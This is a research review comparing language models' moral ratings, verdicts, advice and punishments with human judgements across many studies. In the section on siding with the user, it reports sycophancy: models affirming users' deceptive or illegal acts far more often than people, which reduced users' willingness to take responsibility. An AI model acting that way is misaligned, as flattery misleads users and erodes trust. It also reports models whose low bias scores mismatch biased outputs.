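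The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but their average ratings differed:

| Foundation | Models compared with the panel, on average |
|---|---|
| Care, fairness, liberty | Harsher |
| Authority, sanctity | More lenient |
| Loyalty | More lenient, with the largest gap |

OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings to disloyalty. Ratings were above the human average for three foundations and below it for three, so a single average over all the vignettes could have been close to the human one.

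Kirgis interprets the pattern as a liberal slant. The comments the models added to their ratings partly fit this interpretation, since xAI's models used the language of care and fairness less often than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did.

Part of the pattern could instead come from models giving more extreme ratings than people do. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. The physical-care vignettes describe graver acts than the loyalty ones, so if a model exaggerated the difference between grave and mild acts, its ratings could look harsh about care and lenient about loyalty even if it treated the two foundations alike. Comparing ratings on care and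 loyalty vignettes matched for severity would test this.

A tendency to choose high numbers is a less likely explanation for the main pattern, because it would raise the ratings for all six foundations. But it may have affected some models. Most models rated the breaches of social norms at about 0, while those from xAI and Meta rated them at least as high as people did. Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness, but models that rated violations of care harshly tended to do the same for authority and sanctity, and not especially for fairness. Kirgis thinks this is because all the companies try to prevent toxic output. A tendency to choose high numbers could also explain it, since that would make ratings of different foundations rise together.

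### Are newer models moving away from people?

Kirgis also reports that larger and more capable models are further from the human average, putting less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. The evidence is a plot made with principal component analysis, which here reduces each model's ratings to two coordinates while keeping as much of the variation between models as possible. Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly far from the point for the human average, while smaller and older models are closer, as are those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

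This is fairly weak evidence of a trend. The plot's two coordinates leave out some of the variation, so distances on it can differ from distances in the full set of ratings. The paper includes only two models each from DeepSeek and xAI, and it reports the trend for "almost all" providers in one place and for all major ones in another. A firmer test would calculate each model's distance from human ratings on every foundation, then compare older and newer models from the same company. Kirgis calls the results provocative but preliminary and recommends repeating the comparison with more questions and several human samples.

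Dillion and colleagues found the opposite trend among OpenAI's models. They had 727 Americans rate 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and had four models rate the same scenarios.

| Model | Correlation with people | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | not listed here | 1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | not listed here | 0.57 |

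GPT-5 was neither harsher nor more lenient than people overall. But the scenarios included both good and bad acts, so a model that rated good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did would also show no overall difference. A mean squared error of 1.00 means a typical error of about one point on this scale, while the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points. The results are not broken down by moral foundation, so they cannot show whether GPT-5 is still lenient about disloyalty.

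The GPT-5 version in that study dates from August 2025. Wasson and colleagues tested a later version, GPT-5.2, on some of the vignettes Kirgis used, but only through pairwise comparisons, which cannot show how harshly a model judges. So it is unclear whether the trend Kirgis described has continued in 2026 models.

### Helping strangers and harming the few

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* compares models with people on two attitudes that utilitarianism combines. Impartial beneficence is the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even at a cost to ourselves. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good. The benchmark uses nine statements from a psychological scale, five about beneficence and four about harm, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

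These ratings measure agreement with a statement rather than how wrong an act is, so whether a high rating is harsh depends on the statement. One of the beneficence statements says that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if a donation would do a lot of good, and agreeing with it is harsh towards people who keep their money. Disagreement is the harsh response to one of the harm statements, which says that it is sometimes necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage.

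Fifteen models answered each statement ten times in each of six prompt versions, reasoning before they answered. The table shows some of the averages.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| People without philosophical training ("lay people") | 3.65 | 3.31 |

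Ten of the 14 models with a reported beneficence average agreed with beneficence significantly more than lay people did, and nine of 11 agreed with instrumental harm significantly less. A thorough utilitarian would accept both ideas, but most of the models accepted only beneficence. According to the benchmark, the models also did not match any group of professional philosophers when the philosophers were grouped by the theory they hold.

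Larger models were generally closer to lay people on beneficence, which is another reason to doubt that more capable models always move away from human opinion. However, all 15 models are now old. The significance tests also count hundreds of answers to only four or five statements, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The lay sample had 282 people, 80 per cent of whom had attended college. Its averages may still be fairly typical, since a study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found averages of 3.88 for beneficence and 3.38 for harm.

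The benchmark does not report an average when a model's answers vary too much, because a mixture of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" does not express one position. This rule removed five of the 30 averages. One was Falcon 7B's average for instrumental harm, 3.89, which would have looked like a neutral view close to the human average. Most of the answers must have been near the two ends of the scale, because their standard deviation was 2.72 and the largest possible value at that average is about 3.

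The researchers chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram. The exact value made little difference, because the averages they kept had standard deviations of at most 1.85 and the five they removed had standard deviations of at least 2.28. A more serious problem is that each standard deviation covers several statements, so a model that always accepts one statement and always rejects another could exceed the cut-off even though its answers are consistent. Calculating the standard deviation separately for each statement would avoid this.

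### Matching the average and matching the spread

A model can match the average human rating without matching the range of opinion behind it. Suppose half of a human sample rates an act at 20 and the other half at 80. A model that always answers 50 has the same average, although no person gave that rating. A model that answers 20 half the time and 80 half the time matches both the average and the split. Even then, the two spreads have different sources, because the model changes its answer between repeats, while each person may give the same rating every time.

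*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' moral judgements split in the same proportions as people's. The study used 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, with an average of 32 human verdicts each on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Each of ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. If 55 per cent of people and 95 per cent of a model's answers called the behaviour acceptable, the gap was 0.40.

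The best GPT models had an average gap of 0.25, and Claude models had one of 0.28. Combining the answers of all ten models reduced it to 0.22. The models came close to the human ratings when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the combined group. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.1 on an evenly divided dilemma with 32 human and 32 model verdicts.

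Some of the remaining gap may arise because the models and the people read different texts. The people judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to hide the dilemmas' origin.

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and 35.2 per cent of people's. Prompting the models with values that people tend to mention for each type of dilemma improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3 per cent.

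Asking a model the same question many times may be a poor way to measure how well it can predict human disagreement. Dillion and colleagues asked for a rating of each scenario 500 times and compared the results with answers to prompts that asked directly how human ratings would be distributed. The direct prompts generally came closer to the real distribution. For GPT-5, one of the best methods was to ask what share of people would choose each rating. A model can therefore give nearly identical answers to a repeated question and still predict that people will disagree.

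### What a high correlation can hide

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. They compared ratings from four models with those from 374 Americans, each of whom rated either the original or the reworded versions. The table shows ratings for four examples on a scale from −4 to 4, with the signs reversed so that higher numbers mean worse acts.

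| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | −2.6 → 1.4 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | 2.9 → −0.5 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | 2.8 → −1.2 | 4.0 → 1.6 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | −2.6 → 0.3 | −3.7 → −3.8 |

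People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Centaur's ratings moved by only 1.25, even though it is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The rewording changed the meaning, so a stable rating suggests that the model missed the change. In most tests of rewording, a stable rating is a good sign because the meaning stays the same.

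The correlations between model and human ratings were 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios, but 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. The original correlations were less impressive than they look, because every scenario described an act that people considered clearly good or clearly bad. A model that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would have had a correlation of about 0.99 with the human averages.

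Dillion and colleagues object that some of the reworded scenarios hardly make sense, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63 points, and adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. When Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 clearer variations, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95.

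The objection explains part of the result, but releasing rightfully convicted prisoners is not a confusing scenario, and GPT-4o mini still missed the difference. The adjusted gap is also too uncertain to dismiss, since its confidence interval extends to 1.08 points. Newer models may do better on such cases. Researchers who want to claim that a model judges as people do should include new scenarios with new human ratings, and report the differences in points as well as the correlation.

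### Is distance from the human average a fault?

If a model is meant to stand in for survey respondents, any real difference between its ratings and theirs is an error. It is less clear that a difference is an error when the model gives advice or makes decisions.

One argument for treating distance from human ratings as a fault is that a widely used model with a consistent slant could favour one side of a political disagreement without anyone choosing that outcome. Kirgis calls the apparent drift away from people "(possibly) concerning". Russo and colleagues add that people probably need advice most when opinion is divided, and that seeing several points of view can help them. On this argument, a model that nearly always gives the same verdict on a divided question fails its users, even if most people share that verdict.

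The main counterargument is that the majority can be wrong. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a model that matched their average opinion would have accepted it too. *MoCa* (2023), which compares models with people on moral and causal questions, uses the word "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that more agreement is always better. Snoswell and colleagues also criticise evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements.

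Expert standards can also be flawed. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the criteria that experts had written for *MoReBench* and found that 44 per cent of the sets of criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. When frontier models wrote criteria, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts had listed and added many other considerations. Language models did much of the checking, which may have favoured other models' work, but part of the models' apparent weakness still came from the experts' criteria.

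A model can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the explanations that people and models gave for 500 moral judgements. Several models agreed closely with the human majority, but they referred more often to harm, safety and respect, while people referred more often to promises, trust and the details of the situation. Such a model might agree with people about familiar cases but disagree when a promise conflicts with preventing harm.

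Calling a difference between model and human ratings a fault in the model therefore requires a further argument about who is right. For example, Kirgis suggests that models give disloyalty low ratings because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. An employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year may be telling the truth. If that is why models are lenient towards him, the disagreement is about whether honesty should outweigh loyalty, and surveying more Americans would not settle it.

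## Testing whether ratings match verdicts, advice and punishment

A model can meet every criterion for "consistently harsh" through its numerical ratings alone, but it might still excuse the people it rates severely or advise them gently. To check, a researcher can present the same acts to the same models in several forms. One such act might be a student taking a £10 phone charger from a shop without paying.

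| Response | Question | Harsher answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How wrong was this, from 0 to 100? | A higher number |
| Verdict | Was the student at fault? | Yes |
| Advice | The student asks, "Should I go back and pay?" | Yes |
| Punishment | What fine should the student pay, from £0 to £500? | A larger fine |

Each question needs its own conversation. The researcher then compares the order of the models on each task, since a rating of 70 has no equivalent in pounds. Here are some invented results over many acts:

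| Model | Average rating | Found at fault | Advised to own up | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80% | 45% | £120 |
| B | 50 | 55% | 70% | £60 |
| C | 60 | 70% | 60% | £150 |
| D | 60 | 65% | 50% | £90 |

Model A gives the highest ratings and finds fault most often, but it is the least likely to tell people to own up, and C sets larger fines. "Harsh" would describe A's judgements accurately and its advice badly. (Advice is also the hardest of the four to score. Telling the student to go back and pay could be strict, or it could be a kind way of keeping him out of trouble.)

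None of the studies below ran all four tasks on one set of acts, but each covers part of the comparison.

### Blame in Reddit disputes

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, gave four models 11,270 disputes from the same Reddit forum as the large study of rewording. Each dispute was between the poster and one other person, and at least 70 per cent of the forum's verdicts on it agreed. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female poster and male or female other person, and kept the story the same.

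The table shows how often each model found the poster at fault.

| Model | All versions | Man against man | Man against woman | Woman against man | Woman against woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen-32B | 25% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% |

(The poster comes first in each pair. The first model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger R1.)

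The harshest model blamed posters about six times as often as the most lenient one, although both come from the Qwen family. Chance variation between repeats cannot explain this gap, because when the researchers collected five verdicts for each version of 150 posts, at least 90 per cent of each model's verdicts matched its most common verdict for that version.

People on the forum seem to have blamed the poster in roughly a fifth of these disputes, judging by the figures for posts where Llama's verdict did and did not change. On that estimate, the first two models are much more lenient than the forum. It is harder to say whether Qwen is harsher than the forum, because the prompt offered only two labels, and the same label covered disputes where everyone was at fault and disputes where only the poster was. A model that often blames everyone would therefore look harsh.

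### Separating leniency from a gender effect

General leniency lowers all four percentages in the same row. A gender effect appears as a difference between versions of the same dispute. Comparing these versions removes the effect of the model's usual level of blame, much as a paired comparison of two models removes the effect of the acts' severity.

Having four versions also separates the effects of the two people's genders. Changing only the poster from a man to a woman lowered the share of posters blamed by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the other person from a man to a woman raised it by 2.6 to 9.4 points. Both changes favour women, but the other person's gender had the larger effect, even though the model was not asked to judge that person. With only two versions, such as a man against a woman and a woman against a man, the researchers would have seen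 one combined effect and might have mistaken it for leniency towards female posters.

Sharma and colleagues also report the effect of a female opponent as a change in odds, which makes it look much larger. For GPT-5 mini, the odds of blame rise by a factor of 9.2, although the table shows the rate for male posters rising only from 14 to 23 per cent. The figures are consistent because the change in odds applies to a single dispute, while the rate covers all of them. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises an even chance of a guilty verdict to 90 per cent, but raises a 1 in 1,000 chance to less than 1 per cent. Most of the disputes were clear enough that changing the gender did not alter the verdict.

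Swapping a gender also turns some opposite-sex couples into same-sex ones, which could itself affect the verdict. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 6,855 disputes that did not involve romantic partners, the effect of the other person's gender remained in all four models. The smaller effect of the poster's gender remained statistically significant in three.

### Blaming one person less can mean blaming the other more

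In one dispute, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models excused the poster when his partner was a man, but three found him at fault when his partner was a woman. In its explanation for the version with a woman, GPT-5 mini blamed him for putting pressure on her career and her for enrolling and then quitting.

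A model's verdict on one person in a dispute partly depends on its view of the other, so Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other person in 15 per cent of the posts from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. When that person was a woman, the models rated her as 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict, and as more reasonable and more deserving of sympathy. The verdict was more likely to turn against the poster when the other person's ratings for sympathy, reasonableness or perceived harm rose more, and each of these links was significant in three of the four models. These results show that a model's ratings and verdicts can change together, but they don't prove what caused the verdicts.

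A model that blames only 4 per cent of posters could be lenient towards everyone, or it could be blaming the people they complain about. The simplest way to tell is to ask the model to rate how wrong each person's conduct was. Ratings of 20 for both people indicate leniency, while 20 for the poster and 75 for the other person indicate that the model is siding with the poster.

### Siding with the user

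The poster is also the person telling the story, and models tend to side with whoever is talking to them. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). This figure is relative, so if people had approved of 40 per cent of the actions, the models would have approved of about 60 per cent.

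One user in the study had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home because there were no bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Even the least sycophantic model approved of users' behaviour far more often than people did.

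This leniency can affect what users do next. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility. In one set-up, participants discussed a personal conflict with a model for eight rounds. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic version to regard the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, while remaining polite and acknowledging the user's feelings. Since a reply can be warm in tone and still judge the user harshly, a researcher who scores replies for leniency should look at the verdict.

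None of this means the models are lenient in general. Suppose models A and B rate three versions of a story in which Marta lies to her brother's employer. Nobody in the story asks about the lie in the first version, Marta asks in the second, and the colleague who had to cover the shift asks in the third.

| Who is asking | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the story | 55 | 38 |
| Marta | 35 | 38 |
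| The colleague | 75 | 38 |

A is 17 points harsher than B when no one involved is asking, but slightly more lenient when Marta asks. A's rating shifts 20 points in favour of whoever is asking, while B's stays the same. If a study included only questions from people like Marta, A would appear more lenient than B, even though it is harsher when the colleague asks.

The first row, or the average of the other two, gives the best estimate of A's underlying harshness. Half the difference between those other two rows measures how far A sides with the user. Every version must contain the same facts, because people telling their own story tend to leave out the parts that make them look bad. The effect is worth testing for because changing the viewpoint changed more verdicts than any other edit in the study of rewording.

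Each Reddit post tells only one side of a dispute, so the low rates of blame that Sharma and colleagues found may partly reflect a bias toward the narrator. This problem does not affect their gender comparison, because the narrator tells the story in all four versions.

### Punishing unfair splits

Models have looked much less forgiving when it comes to punishment. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. The splits range from 15 points each to 20 for the divider and 10 for the other player. An observer with 10 points of their own can then accept the split or pay to punish the divider by reducing their earnings to zero. Punishing costs the observer between 0 and 9 points. Each observer made 60 decisions, one for each combination of six splits and ten costs.

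The observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played the game 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

All four models punished more often than people did. For GPT-3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the odds of punishing were 12 to 45 times the human odds. People punished more as the split became more unfair, whereas the models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high. As a result, a player who took just one point from the other often lost everything.

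People punished less as the cost of punishing rose. The models were generally less sensitive to cost, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the cost was higher. This difference between people and models may be due to the fact that the human participants could exchange their points for a very small amount of money, while the models could not.

Liu and colleagues did not ask these models to rate how wrong a 16:14 split was, so we don't know whether they would have rated it as very wrong. A model could rate it 5 for wrongness and still punish it, by following a rule that any unfairness deserves punishment. The game may have encouraged such a rule, since an observer could not take away only two points. A version with adjustable penalties would separate readiness to punish from a preference for heavy punishment.

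The closest thing to a rating was a score from −100 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant) for each observer's reaction to the split. For unfair splits, more negative scores were associated with more punishment, after controlling for cost.

| Observer | Correlation between pleasantness and punishment |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 |
| People | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 |

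Ratings predicted the decisions that followed fairly well in three of the models, but hardly at all in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 still punished far more often than people did.

Both people and models also punished more when they first had to report their feelings as a number, and the increase was larger in three of the models than in people. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' choices. A simpler explanation is that the question draws attention to the unfairness. Either way, a researcher who asks for a rating and a punishment in the same conversation may make the two agree more than they otherwise would.

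The four models date from January 2024 to May 2025, and newer ones have superseded them all. The two that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more as people did, so later reasoning models may be closer still. These results are therefore not a reliable description of the models available in late 2026.

### Is a model that punishes harshly in one case harsh in another?

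*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small single-author study, tests whether prestige sways a model's judgement, but its baseline cases also allow a rough comparison of how severe the models are. In those cases, the models set damages against a company for discrimination, chose a prison sentence for a receptionist who embezzled from patients, and rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10 in a case about a defendant's mental state.

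| Model | Damages | Prison sentence | Death sentence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3m | 3.9 years | 3.8 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9m | 3.4 years | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5m | 3.1 years | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9m | 2.1 years | 3.9 |

The models rank in the same order for damages and prison, with Gemini the harshest and DeepSeek the most lenient. For the death sentence the order nearly reverses, and the two models that were harshest before come third and fourth. Each column is based on one case and about ten answers per model, which is too little data to conclude that harshness with money and prison does not extend to execution. The answers also varied widely, with Gemini's damages ranging from $20 million to $325 million across the two versions of the company case. Claude Sonnet 4 is missing from the table because it gave no usable answers about prison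 or the death sentence.

### Do questionnaire scores predict advice?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the advice the models gave on 227 dilemmas, each related to one of five moral foundations. In one about authority, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an event, and she wonders whether to tell them. Advice to keep quiet counts as support for authority.

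GPT-4o classified each piece of advice by the action it favoured, and its labels matched those of human readers for 88 of 100 sampled pieces. The researchers then ranked 16 models twice for each foundation, by questionnaire score and by how often their advice supported that foundation. The correlations between the two rankings were weakly positive at best, and some were negative, so questionnaire scores did not predict advice well.

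In similar tests of sexism and racism, scores matched behaviour even less well. Models that scored low for prejudice often behaved with more bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and helpfulness. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

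The moral result has some less dramatic explanations. A model can support authority in general and still advise Julia to speak up. The questionnaire scores were also unsteady. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, models kept the same answer to between 40 and 72 per cent of the moral items. Noise of this kind weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of advice score)

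Reliability here is the share of the variation between models that is not noise. If the true correlation were 0.6 and the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, the researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.38. With 16 models, two unrelated rankings can also easily have a correlation anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 by chance. The study is good evidence against using the questionnaire as a shortcut, but it can't rule out a moderate link between moral scores and advice.

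We don't know whether wrongness ratings of specific acts would predict advice any better than general principles do. These ratings are closer to advice, because both require a judgement about a particular situation.

### What models call right and what they say they would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closest to asking several questions about one act. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes have four levels of severity. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered three questions in separate prompts.

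| Question | Average share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 90% |
| Do people report it? | About 50% |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% |

The models' stated decisions match their judgements of what is right but not their predictions of what people would do. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burgling a house, but that loyalty would stop people from doing so. Friendship affects its predictions of human behaviour much more than its judgements of what is right.

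The match between rightness and decisions is less informative than it looks. If a model answers yes to each question 90 per cent of the time, independently of its answer to the other, the two answers will still agree in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Reporting a violent crime is an easy case, so a model is unlikely to approve of one thing and choose another. Milder offences, such as a friend claiming a few pounds too much in expenses, would make a better test because the two answers might differ.

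The third question, "Do you report it?", also only records what a model says it would do. No model in the study could report anyone, and in answering, the model may just be repeating its view of what is right. A stronger test would give the model a simulated job with a working way to file a report, have it discover the fraud during other work, and record what it does.

### The missing comparison

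Two of these studies tested GPT-5 mini. It blamed the poster in 18 per cent of Reddit disputes, and it nearly always answered that it is right to report a crime. These results cannot be combined to show whether the model is lenient or strict overall, because the tasks were different. The first involved quarrels between partners and had a user-like narrator to sympathise with, while the second involved crimes such as burglary.

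Together, the studies give good reasons to expect that the kind of response matters. Models can excuse a narrator while blaming the other person, punish a trivial inequality as heavily as a serious one, and give advice that their questionnaire scores fail to predict. They can also be consistent, as when three of the models' reactions to unfair splits predicted their punishments. But comparing the studies raises the same difficulty. Their models, acts and tasks all differ, so a model that looks harsh in one study and lenient in another may not be inconsistent.

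The literature still lacks a study in which a large group of current models rates, judges, advises on and punishes the same acts. Such a study should use mostly mild acts, vary the user's role and ask people the same questions. It would also need more models than most of these studies had. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated tasks will rank them identically about 4 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 between two tasks, a study needs about 20 models. For a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 29. Models from the same company may respond similarly, in which case the study would need more.

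Until somebody runs that study, it is safest to name both the type of response and the comparison group when describing a model. Ratings can support the claim that a model "rates these acts as more wrong than B does." Calling it "harsher than B" also covers how it would treat the student with the phone charger, so the researcher has to ask it about the fine as well.
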